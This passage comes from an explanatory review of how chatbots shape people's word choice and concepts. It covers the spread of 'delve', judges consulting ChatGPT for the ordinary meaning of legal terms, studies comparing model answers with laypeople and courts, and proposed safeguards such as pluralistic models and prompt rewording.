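Thirteen to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%). In education and business podcasts, it was about 30% above the estimate, though the result for education was just short of statistically significant. Sports podcasts showed a slight decrease.

The researchers then checked whether the method would find effects where there were none. When they applied it to the comparison words, very few departed from their estimates as much as "delve" did. They also tested 28 earlier months as if ChatGPT had been released in each, and the average trend of words typical of ChatGPT stayed flat. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common after the real release, 13 of them by a clear margin, while two clearly became less common.

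This is the strongest causal evidence from the observational studies. It supports the claim that the arrival of ChatGPT changed which words some English speakers use when they talk. It cannot show that the speakers learned the words by using the chatbot, because they may have read them in articles or heard them from colleagues.

A preregistered experiment with 496 people showed that direct contact with a chatbot is enough to change which words people use. Participants played a game in which they guessed which picture a chatbot was describing. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which one the chatbot would use. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its words 58% of the time and the alternatives 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about its vocabulary. Yakura and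 colleagues say the effect is similar in size to those other researchers have found in conversations between people.

These results concern word choice. Someone who has started to say "mug" still picks out the same objects, and a podcaster who "delves" into a subject is doing what she used to call exploring it. The speakers' vocabularies may not even have narrowed, since the words that ChatGPT avoids did not become less common.

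The effect on "delve" also reversed. Its use peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its estimated level without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a sample covering all categories. By then, the press and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid it. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than before.

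### Research topics, users' judgments and Go moves

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI gain citations while the range of topics they collectively study contracts. Much of the AI in that study is machine learning other than LLMs, such as tools that classify images or analyse measurements. These tools predate chatbots and work best in areas where data is plentiful. If researchers moved towards those areas, the range of topics would contract even if no model had supplied a definition.

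Scientists also choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ from their colleagues in ambition, funding or field. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI use and a narrower range of topics go together than that one causes the other. A narrower range of topics also does not imply that concepts have converged, since two biologists who start working on the same proteins may still disagree about what counts as a "function".

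In 2026 Anthropic published a study of "disempowerment" in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, including cases in which users hand their judgments over to it. The study bears on deference more directly than evidence about vocabulary does. A user who asks whether her partner's behaviour is "controlling" and accepts the answer without further thought has deferred to the model on whether the word applies. But her concept of controlling behaviour may not have changed, and a single conversation would not reveal it if it had.

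The frequency of such cases is hard to interpret without knowing how many people use a chatbot. If one conversation in a thousand involved a serious surrender of judgment, 100 million conversations would include 100,000 such cases. Counting cases also doesn't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Some of these users might have relied just as heavily on a friend or an advice column, so showing that the chatbot caused their reliance would require a comparison with people who had no access to one.

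The game of Go provides evidence in the other direction. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported that professional players' moves became more novel after programs appeared that could beat any human. We would not expect this if people simply copied machines and grew more alike. The timing suggests that the programs were responsible, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in how professionals trained.

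The result concerns moves in a game with a clear winner, so, like the AlphaZero chess study, it is hard to apply to a chatbot's account of "fairness". Novel moves also do not rule out convergence, because many players could adopt the same one.

### How far the observations match the models

The invented calculation, Peterson's model and the lock-in hypothesis all predict that rare alternatives lose ground as people rely on AI. Some observations fit this prediction. Sourati and colleagues cite research showing that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied in style. The contraction of research topics resembles Peterson's account more closely, since each scientist gains by working where AI makes research easier, while the field as a whole studies a narrower range of topics. But it doesn't confirm his mechanism, which depends on new generations mistaking a narrowed body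 of knowledge for all there is.

The history of "delve" fits the models badly. In the invented calculation, influence runs only from the model to its users, and the lock-in model doesn't allow for people rejecting an answer because a machine gave it, as real speakers seem to have done with "delve". This kind of avoidance probably protects definitions less than it protects words. People could recognise "delve" as a chatbot's word because they rarely used it themselves, whereas the account of privacy as control was common long before chatbots, so people who hear it have no reason to suspect it came from a machine.

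*RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a similar problem with written sources. A journalist may ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write the article herself. AI-text detectors would not flag it, but its substance comes from the model, and a chatbot that searches the web may later use it as a source. The same thing can happen without AI when many writers rely on the top few search results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. A definition could spread this way without leaving any trace in vocabulary.

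The models' predictions about speed and final outcome are still untested because they depend on numbers that researchers have not measured. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that people used LLMs on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and on about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases late that year. These figures show that exposure is already widespread, but they do not measure the share of people who switch readings in each round, because an author can let a chatbot polish an abstract without adopting its reading of any term.

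The inflow of new readings is just as important and even less well known. If 2% of majority holders pick up the minority reading in each round, it survives with 17% of the population, and if none do, it disappears. Research on *model collapse*, the decline of models trained on their own output, has found a similar dependence. According to work cited by Liapis and Panagopoulos, models avoid collapse when developers add machine-made text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Human communities have their own sources of new readings, including children, immigrants, new technologies and people whose experience does not fit the usual categories.

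A direct test of the predicted decline would track for several years how heavy and light chatbot users sort cases under the same word. Podcasts, chat logs and citations can't provide this evidence. The similarity task used by Marti and colleagues could, but it has so far measured Americans' concepts at only one point in time.

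## Courts that asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of words

Judges have to give written reasons for their decisions, so when a judge consults a chatbot about a word, the opinion may record the question, the answer and what the judge did with it. This makes courts the best documented case of an institution asking machines what words mean.

### Why judges look for ordinary meaning

In law, the *ordinary meaning* of a word is what a typical speaker of the language would take it to mean. It matters most to *textualists*, who hold that judges should give a law's words the everyday meaning they had when the law was written. Textualists turn to other evidence, such as the record of debates in the legislature, only if the words are ambiguous. They argue that this approach keeps judges from reading their own policy preferences into the law and gives people fair notice of what it requires.

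Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, say that the US Supreme Court now takes a textualist approach in virtually every case about a statute, and that most textualists treat ordinary meaning as partly a question of fact. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to find that meaning (quoted in Purushothama, Min and colleagues, *Prompting from the bench*, 2025).

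Judges rarely run such a poll and mostly rely on intuition, imagined examples and dictionaries. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) reviews the weaknesses of these and newer tools. A judge can look through many dictionaries for one that supports the preferred result, and dictionaries define words in isolation, while disputes are often about phrases. Some judges search a *corpus*, a large collection of texts, to see which words occur near the disputed one. But words with similar meanings, such as "pilot" and "driver", can appear near different words.

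Surveys come closest to Roberts's poll, but they are slow and expensive. In *Generative Interpretation* (2023), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman wrote that they knew of no case in which a court had allowed survey evidence to determine what a contract meant. They also cited a finding that almost a third of online survey respondents use LLMs to complete their answers. They proposed that courts ask the models directly. In *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning*, McAdams and Engel made a similar proposal for statutes shortly before a federal judge tried it.

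### A trampoline and an armed robbery

The judge was Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), an insurer had refused to defend a landscaper, James Snell, in a lawsuit. A homeowner had sued Snell, claiming he negligently installed a ground-level trampoline in the backyard. Snell's insurance covered only "landscaping", which the policy did not define.

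Snell had said in his insurance application that his work did not include recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the contract, so the court did not have to decide what the word meant. Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, about the word.

According to Scher, Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful. One limited landscaping to natural features, which would exclude walkways and accent lights. Another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard. Newsom thought all of these were landscaping. "As a lark", he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. Its answer defined landscaping as altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave examples including plants, paths, fences and water features. The answer matched his intuition better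 than the dictionaries did. It doesn't mention trampolines, so someone still has to decide whether a trampoline is enough like a path or a fence to count as landscaping.

Newsom cautiously asked his fellow textualists to "consider—consider—" whether LLMs "might—might—" inform their reading of legal texts. The legal technology site EDRM reprinted his opinion under the title *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), which overstates ChatGPT's part in a case the court decided on the basis of an insurance application.

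He went further in *United States v. Deleon*, also in 2024. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier while robbing a shop. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and give tying, binding and locking up as examples. The court upheld the longer sentence because the cashier had no real choice but to stay where he was.

Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. The wording varied, but the answers consistently defined it as requiring tangible force, through bodily contact or a device. This counted against the defendant's sentence. Newsom still voted to uphold it because earlier decisions bound him, though he thought they were wrong, according to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*. He described LLMs as a possible "auxiliary"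 to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

In both cases, the chatbots' answers matched what Newsom already thought. Scher warns that judges may cite a chatbot when its answer supports their view and ignore it when it doesn't. A chatbot's answer adds little evidence unless the judge would also have reported an unwelcome one.

The two cases are also weak evidence for the fear of Gur-Arieh and colleagues that courts are handing over interpretive authority. The chatbots did not determine either outcome, and Newsom treated their answers as evidence of usage that other evidence could outweigh.

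### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States*, judges Shanker, Howard and Deahl (2025) of the District of Columbia's highest local court used ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge rather than to the meaning of a word. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for over an hour on a 98-degree day, and a trial judge had convicted her of animal cruelty. The majority reversed the conviction because the prosecution had not shown how hot the car became or that Cinnamon suffered.

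Judge Deahl dissented. He had asked ChatGPT whether it was beyond a reasonable doubt that 80 minutes in a car in such heat would create a strong likelihood of harm to a dog. According to the National Law Review, it replied, "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt".

Judge Shanker responded for the majority by asking ChatGPT about an older case. ChatGPT estimated that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid in decent condition would have been worth between $3,000 and $5,000. But the court in that case had held that similar evidence could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the car was worth even $1,000, so ChatGPT's confidence did not match the court's standard of proof. Both sides also doubted that ChatGPT was a good proxy for common knowledge.

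Judge Howard, concurring, approved of both experiments because neither colleague had delegated the decision. He was more concerned about confidentiality. For example, if a judge uploads the briefs before the court announces who will hear a case, the AI company may learn the judge's identity. Howard noted that the local courts had already set up a task force on AI.

Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law, according to Waldon and colleagues. In the United States, lawyers still debate whether courts should. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) says LLM-generated definitions "may influence" how courts interpret policies. Published opinions are an incomplete record, since a judge can consult a chatbot without saying so.

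### Comparing models with ordinary readers

Newsom's questions assume that a model's answers can reflect how ordinary people understand a word. Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 short stories based on real insurance policies. In one, an artist fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures. The tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. The question is whether she is covered by her policy, which insures against a sudden flow of water from an "internal source".

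An earlier study had collected answers to these stories from more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, about 30 per story. Purushothama and colleagues put the same stories to 15 models, using nine wordings of each question. In some they reversed the order of "yes" and "no", in some they asked whether the person was *not* covered, and in others they asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement.

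The models' verdicts were unstable. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of story and model, the model gave both verdicts at least once across the nine wordings. When asked the simplest question, three models each gave the same verdict on all 138 stories.

The figure of 2,061 makes the problem look worse than it is, because one different answer out of nine counts as instability. One wording asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which is confusing for people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 stories. Still, a lawyer could keep trying wordings until one gave the answer they wanted, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

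They then compared the models' answers with people's. For each story, they calculated

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered)

from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. If Δ tracked public opinion perfectly, the share of people who say "covered" would equal 0.5 + 0.5Δ. A model certain of "covered" would then match a unanimous public, and one evenly divided would match an evenly divided public.

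GPT-4 came closest to people's answers when asked the simplest question. Its Δ explained 60% of the variation in those answers (R² = 0.60), but the best-fitting line, roughly 0.57 + 0.26Δ, was much flatter than the ideal one. On that line, about 83% of people say "covered" when GPT-4 gives that answer with complete certainty, and about 31% still say so when it gives the opposite answer with complete certainty. GPT-4 therefore tends to favour an answer more strongly than the public does. In the story about the paint, it strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people chose that answer.

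GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of the stories with the best possible cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. The 83% somewhat overstates GPT-4's accuracy because the researchers used people's answers to choose the cut-off.

Purushothama and colleagues also discuss a study by Martínez, who tested GPT-4 on terms from decided American cases. It matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, or 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that under controlled conditions an LLM can track public consensus at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should think twice about a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. The two sides have similar numbers but judge them by different standards. Martínez compares the model with judges, who in his view also misread the public, while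 his critics ask whether it is good enough to rely on in a trial.

All 15 models are now old, and most had received little training beyond the first stage. The researchers chose them because proponents often argue that the quantity of training text makes models experts on usage. The results are good evidence against that argument but weaker evidence about current chatbots. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was fairly stable across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still matched human judgments only weakly. Better models may therefore become stable before they become accurate.

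### Comparing models with judges

Scher tested GPT-4 Turbo against eight rulings by the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, on whether a text was ambiguous. For each case, he gave the model 100 paraphrases of a legal question and asked for an answer from 0 (a confident "no") to 100 (a confident "yes"). He treated answers near either end as classifying the text as clear.

GPT-4 Turbo differed from the court in four of the eight cases. In one, the court held that airport security officers clearly count as law enforcement officers because a statute includes anyone with power to "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests". The model's answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100 depending on the paraphrase. Scher suspects that it sometimes treated "or" as "and", which would require officers to have all three powers.

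The 50% divergence figure is very imprecise because it is based on four mismatches in eight cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%. The judges also disagreed with each other about ambiguity in three of the cases, so no reader could have matched every judge.

The model also received less context than the court. For a treaty that allowed the extradition of people "charged with" a crime, the judges considered the rest of the treaty and similar agreements, while GPT-4 Turbo received only a general question about the phrase. In a case about a pistol, Scher asked whether the weapon could take a "large capacity magazine", not whether that phrase was ambiguous. A model can confidently classify one pistol even if the phrase is unclear in other cases.

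Scher's results are weak evidence of how well models identify ordinary meaning, because an appeals court's finding of ambiguity is a legal judgment that may rest on precedent, punctuation or policy, and a panel of judges is not a sample of ordinary speakers.

### Recovering the missing term of a contract

The most favourable result for LLMs comes from a different task, predicting missing contract terms. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described an event that would have triggered it. Lay readers correctly predicted what the hidden term provided about half the time, twice as often as chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and LLMs 88%.

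The researchers repeated the test on more than 100 other contracts with similar success. They also rewrote parts of the original contracts, and the models' predictions changed accordingly, so the models were using the text. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and correct about 60% of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than any group of people tested.

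This is good evidence that models can help to work out what the parties to a contract agreed. It doesn't show that they can identify ordinary meaning, and in one respect it is evidence against that. If a model is right 88% of the time and a lay reader 50%, they must give different answers in at least 38% of cases. The model is therefore a better guide than the lay reader to what the parties agreed, but not to how an ordinary reader would understand the contract.

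| Test | What the model had to judge | Yardstick | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purushothama and colleagues | Whether a policy covers a loss | Majority of about 30 laypeople | 83% (GPT-4, best cut-off) |
| Martínez | Disputed terms from decided cases | Majority of laypeople | 78% (GPT-4) |
| Scher | Legal questions from eight appeals | The court's finding on ambiguity | 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Arbel and Hoffman | A hidden contract term | The term the parties signed | 88% (several models) |

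The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because each row measures success at something different. Results also depend on how the question is worded. Purushothama and colleagues tried nine wordings with GPT-4 and report the best result, so a judge who picks one wording without testing it may do worse.

### Agreement among models

Arbel and Hoffman consider it a strength that differently trained models, prompted in various ways, kept giving the same answer. Newsom was similarly reassured when 30 answers about "physically restrained" had a common core. Consistency is valuable in law, where similar cases should have similar results and different dictionaries can support opposing sides.

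Critics worry that consistent chatbot answers can make a word's meaning look clearer than it is. When the task is to recover a hidden contract term, agreement among the answers is a good sign because the parties signed only one version. But ordinary meaning may not be a single fact like this. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would call a trampoline landscaping and 40 would not. If chatbots answered "yes" thirty times, a court would learn the majority view but not that 40 people disagreed.

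That disagreement can decide a case. In two of the appeals that Scher studied, one about crop insurance and the other about the pistol, the court found the text ambiguous and so deferred to a government body's interpretation. GPT-4 Turbo gave confident answers in both. In another case, about the powers of an acting cabinet secretary, its scores never fell below 99.79, although the judges were divided on whether the text was clear. Scher also describes an experiment from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier article, in which models interpreted a loan agreement as clearly ruling out early repayment. The court had held that the agreement was ambiguous.

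Models can agree with each other less than people do, and can give opposite answers with equal certainty. Scher reports a study in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi put identical questions about ordinary meaning to eight models. Agreement among the models was close to zero (0.051), compared with 0.285 among 1,007 people. In *Prompting from the bench*, some models classified every policyholder as covered and another classified none as covered.

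Neither pattern is a substitute for asking people. When models agree, they may simply have learned from the same texts, and when they disagree, the cause may be a quirk of training rather than a real division among speakers. A standard formula from survey research shows how little repeated answers may add. If *n* answers have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

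n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Thirty answers with an invented correlation of 0.9 would be worth about 1.1 independent answers. Asking the same chatbot ten times mainly shows how much its wording varies by chance.

### The arguments against asking, and the replies

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They identify two gaps. The *reliability gap* is that small changes to the model, its settings or the question can reverse the answer. They compare this to a consumer survey of one person, with questions made up on the spot. The *epistemic gap* is that even a perfectly stable answer might measure the wrong thing, just as a survey of people who buy breakfast cereal, however large and careful, could not find the temperature of the sun.

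GPT-5's greater stability therefore answers only half of the objection. Arbel and Hoffman respond to the other half with their hidden terms. Critics had told them that no experiment could validate such a method because legal meaning has no accessible correct answer, but for a hidden term, the signed contract provides one. Arbel and Hoffman also hope to use models for terms the parties never wrote, though the evidence for that use is indirect. Parties may leave a term out because they could not agree on it, and Arbel and Hoffman make an exception for deliberate disagreement.

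Another objection concerns legitimacy. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that people accept a judge's opinion because it comes from reasoned work on the legal materials. A model can produce a persuasive opinion without doing that work, so persuasive writing no longer shows that anyone has done it. This objection is strongest against proposals to let models decide whole cases, and weaker against Newsom, who did his own reasoning and reported ChatGPT's definition along with the dictionaries'.

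Newsom's main argument for consulting LLMs is that their training text ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and so reflects how ordinary people use words. Waldon and colleagues reject this as a misunderstanding of the technology. They deny that the training data reflects natural usage, that developers optimise chatbots to describe usage correctly, and that a chatbot can accurately summarise its own training data.

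Purushothama and colleagues add that models probably draw on what people *say* about words, in sources such as dictionaries and language forums, rather than on how people use them. If so, ChatGPT's account of "landscaping" could partly be a blend of the kind of dictionary definitions that Newsom had found inadequate.

Newsom also argues that chatbots could give the public better notice of the law, since anyone with a phone can ask one what a word means. Scher replies that people may get different answers because they phrase the question differently. A citizen might ask a chatbot what "possession" means and a textualist judge would ask for its "ordinary meaning", but both would read the same text in a dictionary.

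Relying on a chatbot also gives its developer some control over the answer. Most leading chatbots are proprietary, and their makers do not disclose the training data. *Prompting from the bench* shows how much a developer's choices can matter. One Llama model answered that the policyholder was covered in 80 of the 138 stories. After Meta trained it to follow instructions, it gave that answer in none of them. The same kind of training raised the number from 28 to 59 in a larger Llama model. A court that relied on the smaller model after this training would have ruled for the insurer every time, though there is no sign that anyone at Meta meant to change how the models interpret insurance policies.

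### Safeguards in court

Courts could at least require judges to disclose their chatbot queries and the answers. Newsom published his, so anyone could criticise them. If a judge consults a chatbot privately, the losing party cannot challenge the questions or the answers.

Scher argues that judges who consult chatbots privately may already be breaking the rules of judicial ethics. American judges may not have *ex parte* communications, which are contacts about a pending case without the parties present. Good intentions are no defence. A West Virginia court found that a judge acted improperly by phoning a medical centre, even though he only wanted to speed up a payment to an injured child. Scher thinks asking a chatbot is more like making such a call than looking something up, because the chatbot replies in conversation and gives different people different answers.

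The argument depends on a broad reading of the rule. Traditionally, an *ex parte* communication is one made by or for one side, and a chatbot represents neither side. The rules also let a judge take written advice from a disinterested legal expert if the parties have a chance to object and respond. Scher doubts that a general chatbot qualifies as a legal expert. Even so, a court could follow the same procedure and show the parties the question and the chatbot's answer before ruling.

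Waldon and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses LLMs for interpretation choose open models, record the settings, try several models and prompts, verify specific claims and consult experts in the field. Trying several prompts can reveal that an answer is unstable, but it also gives a judge more results to choose from. The judge could avoid choosing among them by fixing the models and wordings in advance and reporting every answer. In their own tests, Waldon and colleagues got opposite answers by changing the wording very subtly, and they warn that a judge could make such changes without noticing.

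Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts treat a model's predictions as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest. The predictions would then be tested by people with a reason to do it well. If the insurer in *Snell* had submitted a chatbot's definition, Snell's lawyers could have shown that another model or wording favoured him. The majority in *Ross* made a related point when it cited websites about shade and dogs' fur but expressed no view on their accuracy, because testing at trial might have shown that they were wrong. Adversarial testing works only if both sides can afford it, and it comes too late if a judge first asks the chatbot after the arguments have ended.

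Arbel and Hoffman also propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties name a model in the contract so that neither side could pick a favourable one later. These clauses suit companies that negotiate their contracts better than they suit people who buy standard insurance, because the insurer would write the clause and could test the models first.

Waldon and colleagues advise judges never to ask a chatbot directly what a legal term means, but think it could serve as a "dialectical" partner that helps them find arguments they have overlooked. In *Deleon*, for instance, a judge could have asked for the best arguments for and against the claim that pointing a gun at someone physically restrains them. The judge could then have assessed those arguments without trusting the chatbot's opinion. A one-sided or incomplete list could still mislead, but the parties' lawyers would have good reason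 to point out what was missing.

The simplest safeguard is not to use chatbots for this purpose. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, considers widespread use undesirable for now because of practical problems with the models, but expects it to grow and therefore recommends how judges should use them. Grimmelmann and colleagues would keep LLMs out of judicial interpretation until someone closes both gaps, though they are more optimistic about other legal work, such as drafting contracts under supervision. Abstaining has a drawback if the alternative is a single judge's intuition and a favourite dictionary. When a case depends on what ordinary people understand by a word, a court could pay for a survey, which courts already accept as evidence in trademark disputes.

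## Safeguards proposed and what tests of them found

When a judge discloses a chatbot query, the losing side's lawyers can look for faults in it, but no one is there to do this for a person who privately asks a chatbot what "privacy" means. Any safeguard for that person has to come from the model, the wording of the request, the design of the tool, or the institution that later uses the answer. Warnings are the easiest safeguard to add, but they did not significantly reduce the influence of biased autocomplete on people's attitudes. The alternatives take more effort, and researchers have tested only some of them.

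### Changing the model

Training models on more varied text probably won't be enough to fix narrow answers. Their training text already describes many more accounts of privacy than usually appear in their answers, and in tests by Murthy and colleagues, post-training alignment usually reduced variety further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) blames *typicality bias*, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. If this is right, developers would have to change the ratings or the rewards as well as the text.

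Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest training models to recognise when a question has several legitimate readings. The model would list the readings or ask which one the user means, and training would sometimes reward a hedged answer over a decisive one. They offer this as a design principle and do not test it. A chatbot that keeps asking what people mean is also slower to use.

Work on *pluralistic alignment* tries to say what a suitably varied model would do. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three versions in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.) If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to question *x*, the model's output is

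M(x) = W(x)

A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a requested perspective, such as a privacy lawyer's. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

These designs protect against different risks. Suppose 60% of people hold the control account of privacy and 40% think of privacy as freedom from surveillance. A distributional model would give the control account in six answers out of ten, which would keep the two shares steady on average. It does little to reduce dependence, because each user still receives one account and may take it for the whole meaning. An Overton-pluralistic model would show both accounts to everyone. A steerable model helps a user who already knows which account she wants, but if a company steers it towards each customer's existing views, groups may end up with separate accounts and never see the others.

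Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and they may exclude a concept that is still being formed by a small group, as "sexual harassment" once was.

Developers have several ways to build such models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models tuned to particular communities each contribute a view and another model merges them. The paper's own method trains a single small model to give several perspectives directly. Ordinary chatbots may already do some of this, since long answers typically include a few perspectives, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers often test distributional models on opinion surveys, but a model could reproduce the public's split over a privacy law and still apply only one concept of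 privacy.

Other developers train models for variety. *PRISM* (2026) gives a model a control that brings out different correct solutions, and reports that this preserves variety during further training on mathematics and code. A program can often check whether an unusual solution works in those fields, but it can't check an unusual definition of privacy in the same way, so this training might reward eccentric definitions along with good ones.

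Using a specialised model is another possible safeguard. Peter and colleagues included ClimateGPT, a model tuned for questions about the climate, in their study of climate answers. Of the post-trained models in the study, ClimateGPT covered the most varied content, and its choice of topics was closest to that of models with no post-training, though it still favoured some topics and neglected others. Peter and colleagues conclude that pluralism requires specialisation, but results from one specialised model can't establish this, because ClimateGPT may differ from the general models in other ways. The researchers add that maximum variety would risk bringing back toxic views, so somebody would need the authority to decide which omissions matter.

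### Changing the prompt

Users can reword their requests without waiting for developers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about…" on 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach.

All five rewordings raised diversity on most embedding-based measures. The poet prompt did best, raising the *effective rank* of the pooled answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) from 44 to 120. Among the answers that a language model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35%.

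The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, which was not statistically significant. The variety of ideas therefore grew by about a fifth at most, while measured variety had almost tripled. This comparison is uncertain because the share of answers that the language model could not sort roughly doubled, and some of those may have contained new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the metaphors were good.

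The same gap could appear with definitions. "Control over personal information" and "the power to decide who knows what about you" share few words but lead to the same verdict in most cases. To find out whether a prompt adds concepts, a researcher could collect 100 definitions from a model, apply each to the same ten cases and count the different patterns of verdicts. If 90 definitions produced one pattern, five a second and five a third, the effective number of concepts would be about 1.5, however varied the wording.

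Asking for something unusual in a prompt also works better for metaphors than for definitions. The same is true of the unrelated or shuffled text that added the most variety in Murthy and colleagues' tests, because someone choosing a privacy policy wants to see the serious competing definitions rather than one that depends on stray text.

*Verbalised sampling*, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, comes closer to this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that the user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. For "privacy", a model might list the control account at 0.45, freedom from surveillance at 0.25, contextual integrity at 0.20 and intimacy at 0.10. A program that draws from this list will return the control account less than half the time, even if the model gives it nearly every time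 when asked for a single definition. A person can read the list instead of drawing from it, but the probabilities aren't survey results, because they don't come from counting how people use the word.

The technique's benefit may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with a plain request for all the answers to a question, and scored both by coverage, which rises as a model finds more of the possible answers. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to the plain request raised the coverage of a small Llama model from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. The wording from the original proposal did worse than the plain request with both models. A user who wants to see rival definitions may therefore do as well by asking a model to "list the main accounts". However, the test used simple questions with many answers,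 and it is harder to check whether a list of accounts of privacy is complete.

Asking a model to brainstorm first has a smaller effect. When Peter and colleagues told commercial models to think of very different climate solutions before answering, their answers focused less on renewable energy. Alternative economic systems came up a little more often but remained rare, and clean transport became rarer.

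Using outside sources or several models can also make outputs more varied. Wright and colleagues found that models made more varied claims when they could draw on search results, and Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied product ideas by pooling several companies' models. Neither study measured concepts. Peter and colleagues say that a model's preferences can persist even when the retrieved text contradicts them.

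### Thinking first and asking afterwards

A better list of definitions protects a user only if she thinks about it. *Cognitive forcing* refers to designs that make people think, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the user has committed to her own. This targets dependence on the model, because the user then has her own categories to compare with the model's.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 393 people that varied when they could use a chatbot. Each participant had either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. The chatbot was available in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

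When participants had 30 minutes, those who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had the chatbot from the start. With 10 minutes, early access to the chatbot led to better essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking varied little between the groups, so people who do worse may not notice.

People who started alone did better whether they got the chatbot late or never got it, so the experiment supports thinking first more clearly than asking the chatbot afterwards. It also measured the quality of arguments rather than the variety of concepts behind them, and people can write good essays that all rest on the same concept. For someone who has ten minutes to define "privacy" before a meeting, the result counts against the safeguard.

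Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that chatbots show several interpretations side by side by default, with a short reason for each and a note of where they differ. Users could switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives", or ask how the answer would change under another standard. A test would need to check what users do with the display, since they might adopt whichever interpretation comes first.

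In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Advait Sarkar argues that AI should act as a "provocateur" that criticises a person's work. If someone asked such a tool to approve a definition of privacy as control, it might reply that a worker who needs the job has little control over what she signs. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) describes an early prototype but leaves open when these provocations should appear and what form they should take.

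*It makes you think* (2025) tested provocations with 24 people who had to draw up a shortlist. The system proposed factors for judging the candidates, much as a model would if asked what "qualified" means. Some participants also saw provocations, which were criticisms of the suggestions and alternatives to them. The provocations led people to reflect on their own thinking and question the suggestions, though their reactions depended on things like how urgent the task was and how much they knew about it. The evidence is qualitative and doesn't show whether the participants' final criteria became more varied. The study calls for ways to measure the effect.

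Criticism from the same model may also stay within that model's framing. If a chatbot's answers define privacy as control, its objection could be that the consent form is unclear, not that consent may be the wrong test. If everyone received that objection, their definitions could even become more alike.

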